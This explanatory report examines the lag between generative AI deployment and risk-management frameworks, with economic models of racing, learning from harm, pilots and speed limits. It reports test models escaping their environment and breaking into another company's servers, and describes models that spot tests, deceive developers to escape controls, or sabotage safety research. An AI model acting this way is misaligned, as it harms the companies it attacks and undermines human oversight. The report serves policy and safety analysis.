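# The gap between generative AI deployment and risk management, and whether incidents slow deployment

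## Deployment, frameworks, incidents and slowdowns

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of text, images, sound or code and uses them to produce new material. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known examples. The same models now also work as agents, which browse the web, write and run programs, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them and release new ones every few months.

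Standards, company policies and laws for managing the risks of generative AI have developed more slowly than its deployment. Many people who see this gap expect that an incident will eventually expose how thin the oversight is, and that developers will then test more and release more slowly. Events in the summer of 2026 seemed to fit this expectation. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, and in August OpenAI slowed some of its training. It is harder to say whether incidents generally have this effect, partly because "deployment", "incident" and especially "slowdown" each cover several different things.

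### From training to release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of developing a model. Developers first gather and clean the data. They then spend weeks or months on pre-training, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to run the model through billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, they refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good outputs, alternating this with tests until it meets their specifications. Next they add the parts that turn it into a product, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. They then deploy the model, which means putting it to use, whether with customers or inside the company that built it.

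A company can release a model gradually, starting with a small group of customers. It can also keep the model on its own servers and give customers online access, which lets it add filters, cut off abusers or withdraw the model later. If it publishes the weights, the numbers set in training that make the model work, anyone can download them and the company cannot recall the copies.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Some evaluations are fixed sets of questions or programming tasks, while in others a "red team" tries to make the model misbehave. (In risk-management standards, evaluating a risk means comparing an estimate of it with a limit chosen beforehand.) Companies and governments base release decisions partly on these tests, but a model can do well on them and still be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models that researchers had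 tuned to sound warm. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models did. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Some faults will therefore be discovered only after deployment, which is why people expect developers to learn from incidents.

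A model can cause harm before it is released to customers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. Internal models write code, run experiments and generate training data for their successors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes how such a model could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in software or poison the next model's training data if it pursued aims its developer never intended or if an intruder had tampered with it.

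According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal use, governance of such use appeared to be absent in April 2025, although most of the 20 or so legal texts it examined used "deploy" in a way that could include internal use. Rules have since begun to cover it. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries, but Charnock and colleagues note that it does not specify what those summaries should disclose. One of the models in the July break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that took effect only at launch would not have applied to it.

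### Standards, company policies and laws

A risk-management framework is any written system for finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI. Frameworks differ in who writes them and in what happens to an organisation that ignores them. An organisation faces few consequences for ignoring a voluntary standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body that publishes technical guidance. Other frameworks, such as SB 53, are legally binding.

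A frontier safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy requires additional safeguards for a model rated "High" and stops further development of one rated "Critical" until the safeguards meet a stricter standard. A test result is therefore enough to trigger a slowdown under this policy, even without an incident.

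The kinds overlap. For example, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies sign it to help them comply with the AI Act, which is law.

### Incidents, near misses and warning shots

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. If people or luck prevented the harm, the event is a near miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared official definitions and found that not all of them define an incident this way.

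| Definition | Harm that has happened | Harm that has not happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports | Counts, for people, property or the environment | Near misses count |
| OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries | Counts, including breaches of rights and disruption of critical infrastructure | Does not count |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Counts if grave, such as a death or serious damage to property | Does not count |
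| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Counts in cases of death, bodily injury or catastrophe | Counts if a model deceives its developer to escape controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk |

These differences determine what gets reported to the authorities. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law's clause on loss of control applies only where someone dies or suffers bodily injury, so it would not cover a model that escaped a test and broke into another company's computers if nobody was hurt. Other dangerous industries systematically collect reports of near misses, which expose hazards before they cause harm, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing this.

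A warning shot is an incident that does limited harm but shows that much greater harm is possible. The term implies a judgement about the future, which "near miss" does not. A chatbot that almost gives one patient a fatal dose has produced a near miss, and whether it is also a warning shot depends on what the fault implies for other patients and other systems. A warning shot can go unnoticed, unlike a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem. If people use the term only for incidents that changed something, the claim that warning shots change conduct becomes true by definition.

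### Four ways to slow down

"Slowdown" can mean any of four steps, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

A company can restrict a product by switching off a feature, limiting a model to vetted users or withdrawing it, though the company may keep using the model itself. It can also delay a release. In the meantime it can use the finished model internally, for example to write code, so a delay may reduce deployment outside the company while increasing it inside. Pausing training delays future models but does not affect products already on the market. Several developers can also accept a shared limit, for example on how capable a model any of them will train before certain safeguards exist.

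OpenAI paused some of its model training in August 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest deployment models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Reuters called this a slowdown in its headline, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), while ABC News called it a partial pause in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

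The August pause also involved only one company. A firm that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals, so a unilateral step can change who leads without changing how fast the field moves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards and that OpenAI would act unilaterally in the meantime, ABC News reported. The pause is therefore evidence about one developer's training, but it provides very little evidence about the pace of the industry and none about how many people use AI products.

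### Why rules arrive late

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology grows exponentially, while law and social institutions change in small steps. Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

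Technical change can also make the content of rules outdated. Some rules select models for scrutiny by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers then found that they could greatly improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer while it answers, and a threshold based on training does not account for those gains.

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody then knows its effects well enough to say what to change. By the time wide use shows the effects, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Faster legislatures would ease the pacing problem but not the early ignorance in Collingridge's dilemma. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem for AI as the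 "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench useless or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

People can learn about a technology's harms in two ways. Learning by doing means using more of the technology, and learning by waiting means letting time pass at the same level of use. Collingridge favoured trial and error in small steps, with flexible designs, so that people could learn while the consequences of mistakes were still small.

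This dilemma also applies to the hope that incidents will make AI developers more careful. Incidents supply the missing knowledge, but mostly once a technology is in use, and growing use makes it harder to change. Relying on incidents can work only if the informative ones happen while changing course is still practical.

### Three links and the evidence for each

The hope depends on three claims: a gap exists between deployment and risk management, incidents reveal weak oversight, and incidents lead to better evaluation and slower deployment. Evidence for one does not support the others. For example, a gap could persist for years without a visible incident, and a scandal could lead a company to scale back deployment even if its oversight had been sound.

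Showing that a gap exists requires comparing how organisations use AI with the controls they apply at the same date. Counting frameworks is not enough, because an organisation may ignore its own policy or follow one that does not work. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well current practices reduce risk in the real world.

People often describe the gap by calling risk management "immature", but there is no single measure of maturity. Ziosi and colleagues note that established practice does not require a single number for each risk, and that scores can mislead by seeming precise and hiding uncertainty. Combining risks is even harder because money lost to a cyberattack, deaths from a biological weapon, a discriminatory decision and a loss of public trust have no common unit. In their policies, companies tend to judge each danger separately and often leave open whether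 one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable. The American aviation regulator sets an acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, which outsiders can use to judge an airliner, but frontier AI has no such figure. A developer may have careful thresholds for biological weapons but hardly any rules about which employees may run its newest model, so whether its risk management counts as mature depends on which danger is being considered. Any maturity score also depends on what its makers chose to count, whether written policies, trained staff or completed tests.

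An incident can be attributed to weak oversight only if someone traces it to a control that was missing, ignored or too weak. To do that, investigators need access to the system's logs and to the decisions behind it, and developers hold most of both. A rising incident count doesn't show that oversight is weak, because more users and more journalists covering the subject would raise the count even if oversight had not changed.

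The effect on conduct is the hardest to establish. Establishing it requires a record of what a developer did before and after an incident, a reasonable idea of what it would have done anyway, and a check on whether the change lasted. The pause of August 2026 shows the difficulty. Hürriyet Daily News attributes it to the July incident and to tests indicating that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the rating at which the company's own policy already called for a halt. Because the two developments came within weeks of each other, an outsider cannot tell whether either would have been enough alone. An incident may also lead to better evaluation without slowing deployment, since a company that responds by building quicker and more reliable tests may reach its next release sooner.

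## Economic models of racing and of learning from harm

A developer may knowingly release a model with inadequate safeguards because it expects a rival to release one first if it waits. Game theorists have worked out conditions under which every developer would do this, even though all of them would prefer a slower and safer race. Their models offer one explanation for the gap between deployment and risk management. Economists have also modelled how widely to deploy a technology while still learning how harmful it is. That work bears on the hope that incidents will make developers more careful, since it sets out when what people learn from an early harm is enough to justify the harm.

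### Racing against the common interest

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two teams racing for supremacy in a field of AI. The race takes a fixed number of steps. The team that finishes first wins a large prize, and teams that finish together split it. Each team can follow safety procedures or skip them. Skipping them saves money and multiplies the team's speed by s, so with s = 2 the team finishes in half the time. Skipping them also creates a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything the team has earned.

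Suppose a careless team works twice as fast as a careful one (s = 2) but has a 0.7 probability of losing any prize it wins (p = 0.7), and that two careful teams earn 50 each. Han and colleagues measure earnings per step, so a prize won in half the time counts double. A careless team racing a careful one wins the whole prize of 100, doubled to 200 for speed, and keeps it with probability 0.3, so it expects 60. Two careless teams expect 30 each.

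| Expected earnings | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 50 | 0 |
| Careless team | 60 | 30 |

Each team does better by being careless, whether its rival is careful or careless. Both therefore cut corners, even though neither is mistaken about the danger, and each expects 30 instead of the 50 it would have had if both had been careful.

More generally, two careful teams do better than two careless ones when s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p > 1 − 1/s. To see which conduct spreads, Han and colleagues imagine a population of teams that race in pairs and tend to imitate whoever earns more. Carelessness takes over if it earns more on average against an even mix of careful and careless rivals. That happens when 3s(1 − p) is greater than 1, or p < 1 − 1/(3s). Caution is therefore better for the teams collectively, but racing spreads anyway,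 when

1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 2, this zone runs from 0.50 to about 0.83. Below 0.50, the teams gain more from speed than they lose from disasters. Above 0.83, the danger is so great that caution spreads without outside pressure.

The same payoffs imply that the remedy differs within the zone. At p = 0.8, a team facing a careful rival expects 40 if it is careless and 50 if it is careful too. It cuts corners only because it cannot be sure its rival will be careful, so a credible assurance would be enough to stop it. Below p = 0.75, each team would cut corners even if it were certain its rival would be careful, so an agreement would need enforcement. Whether antitrust law would allow competitors to make such an agreement is a separate question.

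These limits hold only when there are two teams and the final prize, spread over the steps of the race, is far larger than what the teams earn from products along the way. In one of the paper's examples, the prize is worth 100 per step and the product market is worth 4. With N teams, the lower limit stays the same, but the upper limit becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five teams with s = 2, the zone reaches 0.96, because a larger group is more likely to include a team that cuts corners and wins.

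If the prize is so distant that current sales matter more, speed is no longer important. Caution then prevails unless disaster and detection are both fairly unlikely. Han and colleagues even find cases in which teams in such a long race take fewer risks than would be best for them. It therefore matters a great deal whether frontier developers are in a short race or a long one, which depends partly on how near they believe the prize is.

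The size of the zone also affects what an incident could achieve. Suppose an incident leads both teams to raise their estimate of p from 0.55 to 0.8. With s = 2, both values lie inside the zone, so the teams would keep cutting corners, though with a better idea of the risk. They would change their conduct only if their estimate rose above 0.83. An incident might do more good by leading someone to invent quicker safety tests. If these cut the advantage of skipping safety from s = 2 to s = 1.5, the zone's upper limit would fall to 0.78, and teams facing p = 0.8 would become careful.

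Han and colleagues assume that a team caught being careless loses only that step's revenue and keeps its place, so catching careless teams does little in a short race. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) gives private regulators the power to slow such a team down, which threatens its chance of winning the prize. In their model, the government pays these regulators. If it pays only for catching unsafe companies, a good regulator soon loses its income, because companies see how hard regulators are looking and behave safely. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators at all times except when they miss unsafe conduct that they should have detected. The government then needs a way to learn of the misses, and an incident might be one.

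### When one firm's disaster hurts everyone

In the basic race, a disaster ruins only the team that caused it. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a careful team loses some or all of its earnings when its careless rival has a disaster. In a short race, this does not change the limits, because the careful team has already lost the prize to its faster rival and has almost nothing more to lose. In a long race, the careful team does have earnings to lose, and sharing the damage makes carelessness more common because caution no longer protects the careful team.

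In this version, a rival's disaster still doesn't harm a careless team. Suppose instead that any disaster wiped out both teams, and that the careless teams' risks were independent. Two careless teams would then both survive with probability (1 − p)². For s = 2, the zone would run from about 0.29 to 0.78, which is wider than before. Each team has slightly more reason to be careful, but the benefit of both being careful increases much more, so they race against their common interest in more cases.

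Han and colleagues also judge the collective outcome by the teams' average earnings, so the limit of 0.50 is the risk at which racing stops benefiting the teams. People who would suffer from a disaster without sharing in the prize would want caution at a lower risk.

Two papers from 2026 assume from the start that a disaster harms every firm. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms advance their capabilities while a safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a constant speed. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and its risk depends on how far the most advanced model is above the threshold, not on how fast capabilities are advancing. If the firms pause, the risk therefore continues until the threshold catches up with that model.

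*Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines how firms behave when they can see such a disaster coming. If the risk is high enough relative to profits, each firm wants to stop, provided its rivals also stop. But when firms cannot reliably observe each other's progress, they enter a war of attrition. Each holds out hoping the others will give up first, so the race could continue for some time even if all of them want to stop. Better monitoring of rivals might therefore slow the race as much as better knowledge of the danger, which the firms already have.

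People in a laboratory game seem to respond to rivals in a similar way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster but added to their own risk. The researchers varied the maximum risk across three versions of the game and examined whether players responded mainly to that risk, to their own willingness to take risks or to their position in the race. According to the paper's title, falling behind drove players towards unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, a developer set back by an incident may be the most likely to cut corners afterwards. This evidence is only suggestive, because players in an experiment have no board, engineers or customers.

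### Learning by waiting

Race models usually treat the probability of disaster as known. For generative AI it is unknown, which is a reason to go slowly even without rivals. The right pace depends on what reveals the danger.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random time, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The more the technology has improved by then, the more damage it does.

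In this model, society learns from each year that passes without a disaster, which slightly lowers the probability μ that the technology is dangerous. If a real danger would appear at a yearly rate λ, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) while no disaster occurs. Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with μ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so a real danger would take 20 years on average to appear. With these values, 20 years without a disaster reduce the probability of danger from 20% to about 8%, and 40 years reduce it to about 3%.

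A sector should switch to the new technology once its gain today exceeds μ × λ × η × the lasting loss from being stuck with a harmful technology, where η is the chance of being stuck. Sectors that could do little harm switch first, and the others follow as μ falls, so deployment is slow at first and speeds up later. In the example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. Full deployment then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

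If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, the best path takes almost 60 years. Faster growth makes the best path slower, even though it makes the technology better, because a later disaster does more damage and a short delay gives up less relative to the large benefits still to come. The result depends on the damage being large. Where damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth justifies faster deployment.

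In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Where the harm falls mostly on other people, sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI that floods its platform with disinformation. A uniform tax can slow adoption but cannot correct the order. A government can improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a better record.

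The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI, and they acknowledge huge uncertainty about all such values. They also assume that people learn as much from a given number of quiet years when one sector uses the technology as when all of them do. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread deployment. If that is wrong, a cautious society could wait decades and learn very little.

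### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reverses that assumption. In the paper's two-period model, people can discover harm only through use, and the probability of noticing a real danger in the first period equals the scale of deployment. If a technology is used at one-tenth of full scale, the chance of noticing a real danger in that period is one in ten.

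The chance to learn from early use favours faster deployment if deployment can be reversed. Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, but there is a 0.3 chance that the technology is harmful and also causes damage of 4 per period. Deploying it produces an average loss of 0.2 in the first period but reveals whether it is harmful. Society then keeps it only if it is safe, so the average gain in the second period is 0.7. Over both periods, the average net gain is 0.5, which makes deployment worthwhile despite the expected initial loss.

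If deployment cannot be reversed, anything learned about its harms comes too late for everything already in use. Gans compares an optimistic planner, who would deploy the technology given the current odds, with a pessimistic one, who would not. He also analyzes "lab learning", in which a danger can be discovered without any deployment, and which corresponds to learning by waiting.

| How harm comes to light | If deployment can be reversed | If it cannot be reversed |
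|---|---|---|
| Through use | Deploy faster | Optimists deploy more slowly; pessimists may try some deployment |
| In the lab, with time | No change | Optimists deploy more slowly; pessimists do not change |

Each entry compares a planner who can learn with one who cannot. Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mostly about facts, namely how dangers become visible and whether anyone can withdraw the technology afterwards. The answers probably differ from one danger to another. A laboratory test may show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but it is less likely to show how chatbots affect students' motivation when a whole school system uses them, because that depends on how millions of people adjust. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless at first and changes behaviour only once it is in wide use. Deployment is hard to reverse once a company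 has published a model's weights, or once schools or businesses have reorganised around a product.

If society can limit damage once it appears, for instance with better cyberdefences, learning by doing causes less harm, but it is also less useful because there is less damage to avoid. Gans finds that when use can be reversed, spending on limiting harm weakens the case for deploying quickly in order to learn.

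### What a pilot is worth

A small trial looks like a sensible compromise, and a simple example shows what that depends on. Suppose there are two periods and a technology is safe with probability 0.8. If it is safe, it yields 10 per period at full scale. If it is unsafe, it yields nothing and causes an irreversible loss of 100 at full scale, or proportionately less at a smaller scale.

Releasing it fully at the start gains 20 with probability 0.8 and loses 100 with probability 0.2. The average result is 16 − 20 = −4, so doing nothing would be better.

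Now suppose the developer spends the first period on a pilot at one-tenth of full scale, and that the pilot always reveals any danger. A safe technology gains 1 in the pilot and 10 after full release, which contributes 0.8 × 11 = 8.8. An unsafe technology loses 10 in the pilot and is then abandoned, which contributes 0.2 × −10 = −2. The plan's expected value is 6.8, so the pilot makes the project worth starting, which it was not without one.

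The improvement depends on the pilot revealing the danger. Suppose it does so only with probability q, and the developer proceeds to full release whenever no danger is revealed. With probability 0.2 × (1 − q), the technology is unsafe but the pilot does not reveal the danger, and full release then causes the remaining loss of 90. The plan's value falls to 6.8 − 18(1 − q).

| Probability that the pilot reveals a danger (q) | Value of a pilot followed by release if nothing is seen |
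|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.62 | about 0 |
| 0.4 | −4, the same as immediate full release |
| 0.1 | −9.4 |

The plan is worth more than doing nothing only if q is above about 0.62. If q is below 0.4, the plan is worse than releasing everything at once, because the developer gives up most of a period's gains and gets little information in return. The last row uses Gans's assumption that the chance of noticing a danger equals the scale of use. If that assumption is right, a one-tenth pilot followed by release is the worst of the three plans.

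The 0.62 threshold for beating inaction depends on the two-period horizon. If the benefits lasted longer, the threshold would be lower, and immediate release might itself be worthwhile. The 0.4 would not change, because the pilot delays full release by one period however long the benefits last.

Most of the loss at low q comes from treating an uneventful pilot as grounds for release. With q = 0.1, such a pilot lowers the probability that the technology is unsafe only from 20% to about 18%. A developer who understood this would not release it, and would lose only 1.2 on average, from the pilot. But an uneventful pilot looks the same whatever q is, and a developer eager to launch has a strong incentive to assume that q is high.

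People can learn from incidents only if the incidents occur and someone notices them while the scale is still small. If a dangerous product has an 80% chance of causing an incident during the pilot and the developer has a 70% chance of recognising it, q is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is too low in this example. Reporting systems for incidents and near misses can raise the second probability but can do little about the first, which depends on the type of danger. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice once in a thousand conversations will give it many times in a modest trial. A model that causes trouble only when it has wide access to other companies' systems, or when thousands of copies interact, may do nothing unusual in a pilot.

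Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage rule based on this kind of trial. A regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a restricted test, then uses the test results to approve the product or withdraw it. They prefer this to taxing developers for expected harm, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each believes. In their model, the rule achieves the best outcome for society. In practice, the second decision depends on the quality of the test, and a regulator would have to estimate q to know whether a clean result was informative.

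### Speed limits

Both ways of learning probably operate at once, and companies know more about their own technology than regulators do. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines what a regulator should do when it knows less than the firm. In the paper's model, the firm learns both as it scales a technology up and as time passes, and it cannot scale back down. It wants to expand more than society does, either because it escapes some of the harm or because it takes a disproportionate share of the gains. The regulator does not know what the firm has learned or exactly how much more it wants to expand.

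Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology may grow in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now. Below the cap, the firm chooses freely and pays no tax. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee across everything the firm might learn or want.

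The proof has two cases. If the firm grows up to the cap, it follows the path the regulator would have chosen anyway. If it stays below the cap, it has some reason to wait, and a reason strong enough to restrain an eager firm would also restrain a more cautious society. A tax on growth below the cap would therefore only distort a choice that already serves society well.

They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only rule with that guarantee which a regulator would never want to abandon halfway. This matters because a firm that expects the regulator to change its mind has a reason to behave strategically in the meantime.

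The "worst case" here covers the regulator's ignorance about the firm, but not a mistaken view of the technology. The regulator sets the cap based on an initial probability that the technology is beneficial, so a regulator who starts far too confident will set the cap far too high. The result also assumes that the regulator can observe the technology's scale and stop the firm from exceeding the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set such limits and how anyone would monitor and enforce them.

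A hard quota also protects against the overconfidence that can develop when no harm has occurred. *Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), studies dangers that come in rare, extreme events, such as an engineered pandemic. Until such an event happens, a developer can remain just optimistic enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Under a simple tax on development, society's losses in such cases have no upper limit. A hard quota limits them because it applies however confident the developer has become.

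These results don't determine when a cap should bind. In the June 2026 version of *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight because, in their view, more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. The break-in at Hugging Face happened the following month. An adaptive limit is supposed to respond to such incidents, but the theorem doesn't specify how much a given incident should lower the cap.

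### Risk ceilings and deadlines

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) examines two promises that advocates of slower AI development tend to make together. One is a risk ceiling, which limits the chance of catastrophe in any month, and the other is a deadline, which limits how late any stage of development may arrive so that a rival does not overtake. Gan shows that a regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody knows how productive it is.

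In Gan's main scenario, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the danger would have to be halved about 5.8 times. If a laboratory put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at Gan's baseline productivity, or about 17 months in total. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the baseline, even devoting all the computing power to it for 30 months would not be enough, and no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

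Gan also describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the baseline. The laboratory stops advancing its models for a year, puts all its computing power into safety, and then follows its original development schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples during the year, so the original schedule now needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. At the 69% level, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed baseline. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

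A pause without safety work would do much less. Gan separates the danger of running a model, which accumulates every month, from the danger of building a stronger one. Spreading the same progress over more months adds to the danger of running models and does not change the danger of building them, so slower development can increase the total risk if nobody uses the extra time to make the models safer.

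The 75%, the 18 months and the year of permissible delay all come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are judgements, not estimates from data, and surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10%. Gan finds that a lower starting risk leaves the productivity requirements unchanged as long as the ceiling falls in proportion. The paper does not model the rival or whether the laboratory would obey. Both problems are central to the race models, in which a firm that halted alone for a year could lose the prize to a rival.

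### A simulated market

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates developers, an evaluator and a regulator together. Six AI companies compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. Funders and news media also respond to events. Language models make the decisions of the companies, funders and regulator, while customers follow fixed rules. The companies divide their budgets among research, safety and product development, and spending on safety makes incidents less likely.

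The main experiment tested whether secrecy would bring scores on benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare models, closer to customer satisfaction. Companies that know what a benchmark rewards can raise their scores without improving what customers get. Keeping the test secret narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three, so making evaluation harder to game can make some results more misleading. In the clinical reasoning benchmark, for example, the secret version gave less credit for medical knowledge and more for general reasoning. Companies had already developed general reasoning because other benchmarks rewarded it, so their scores rose without doctors being any better served.

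In one example run, the market leader suffered a critical incident and lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single round. The regulator ordered an audit five rounds later, and by the end of the run the company had recovered to about 68% of the market. The company lost customers before the regulator acted, but that loss follows from the rules Dave and colleagues wrote for how customers react to incidents. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and say that it does not predict any real market. The simulated companies also choose only how to spend their budgets, not whether to hold back a release, so the run cannot show an incident delaying one.

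The other models share this limitation. Han and colleagues fix the probability of disaster in advance, so nobody in their race learns anything from an accident. In Gans's model, a planner who sees harm withdraws the technology whenever that is possible. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main case, every sector that can switch back after a disaster does so. When an incident leads to restraint in these models, it is because their authors assume a decision-maker who responds sensibly. The models cannot show that a real company under pressure from investors and rivals would respond in the same way.

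These models also cannot show how large the gap is now, because none of them measures any company's existing controls. Their results depend on assumed values, such as the speed gained by skipping safety or the chance that a pilot reveals a danger. Estimating that chance would require records of the dangers that pilots missed as well as the ones they caught.

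## Reviews of the frameworks

Standards bodies, companies and legislatures have written many documents on managing AI risks, and several groups have graded them. The reviews show what organisations have promised, how precise the promises are, and how long after the models they were made. They show much less about what happens inside the companies, because outsiders can check very little of it.

### Two general standards

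The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a hospital that wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions would govern by deciding who is accountable for the chatbot and writing rules for staff. It would map by working out who will use the chatbot and what could go wrong, such as the chatbot recommending a wrong dose. It would measure by testing for those faults and tracking them after launch. It would manage by deciding which problems to fix first, whether to go ahead, and how to switch the chatbot off if necessary.

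NIST's framework lets each hospital decide how much risk is acceptable, so two hospitals could follow every step and one could launch a chatbot that the other would reject. NIST also does not certify anyone for following the framework.

In July 2024, NIST added a companion profile for generative AI that names twelve risks and suggests more than 200 actions. Some of the risks, such as leaks of private data, are familiar from older software, while others are more specific to generative models, such as "confabulation", NIST's word for confidently stated falsehoods. The list has no separate heading for autonomous agents, which have since become a major use of frontier models.

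ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI and the AI's effects on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. It must also justify leaving out any of the 38 controls listed in an annex. An outside auditor can certify the management system, but certification does not mean that the auditor found any particular model safe, because the organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk.

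Both standards have some influence. About a third of the businesses surveyed for Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI, named each of them as shaping their practice. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit new Californian and European rules and lists both standards among its influences. But neither standard sets a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must stop, and the frontier companies wrote their own policies to set such levels.

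### From a threshold to a halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical frontier safety framework. It begins by setting criteria for which capabilities to track. A capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI found that three capabilities met these criteria: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that speeds up AI development.

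Each capability has two thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if, for example, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

OpenAI then tests its models against the thresholds, using automated evaluations that it can run often and slower studies that check the automated results. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and recommends safeguards. The company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject the recommendations. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs strong protection against theft. It also needs safeguards against misuse before customers get it, and safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside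 the company.

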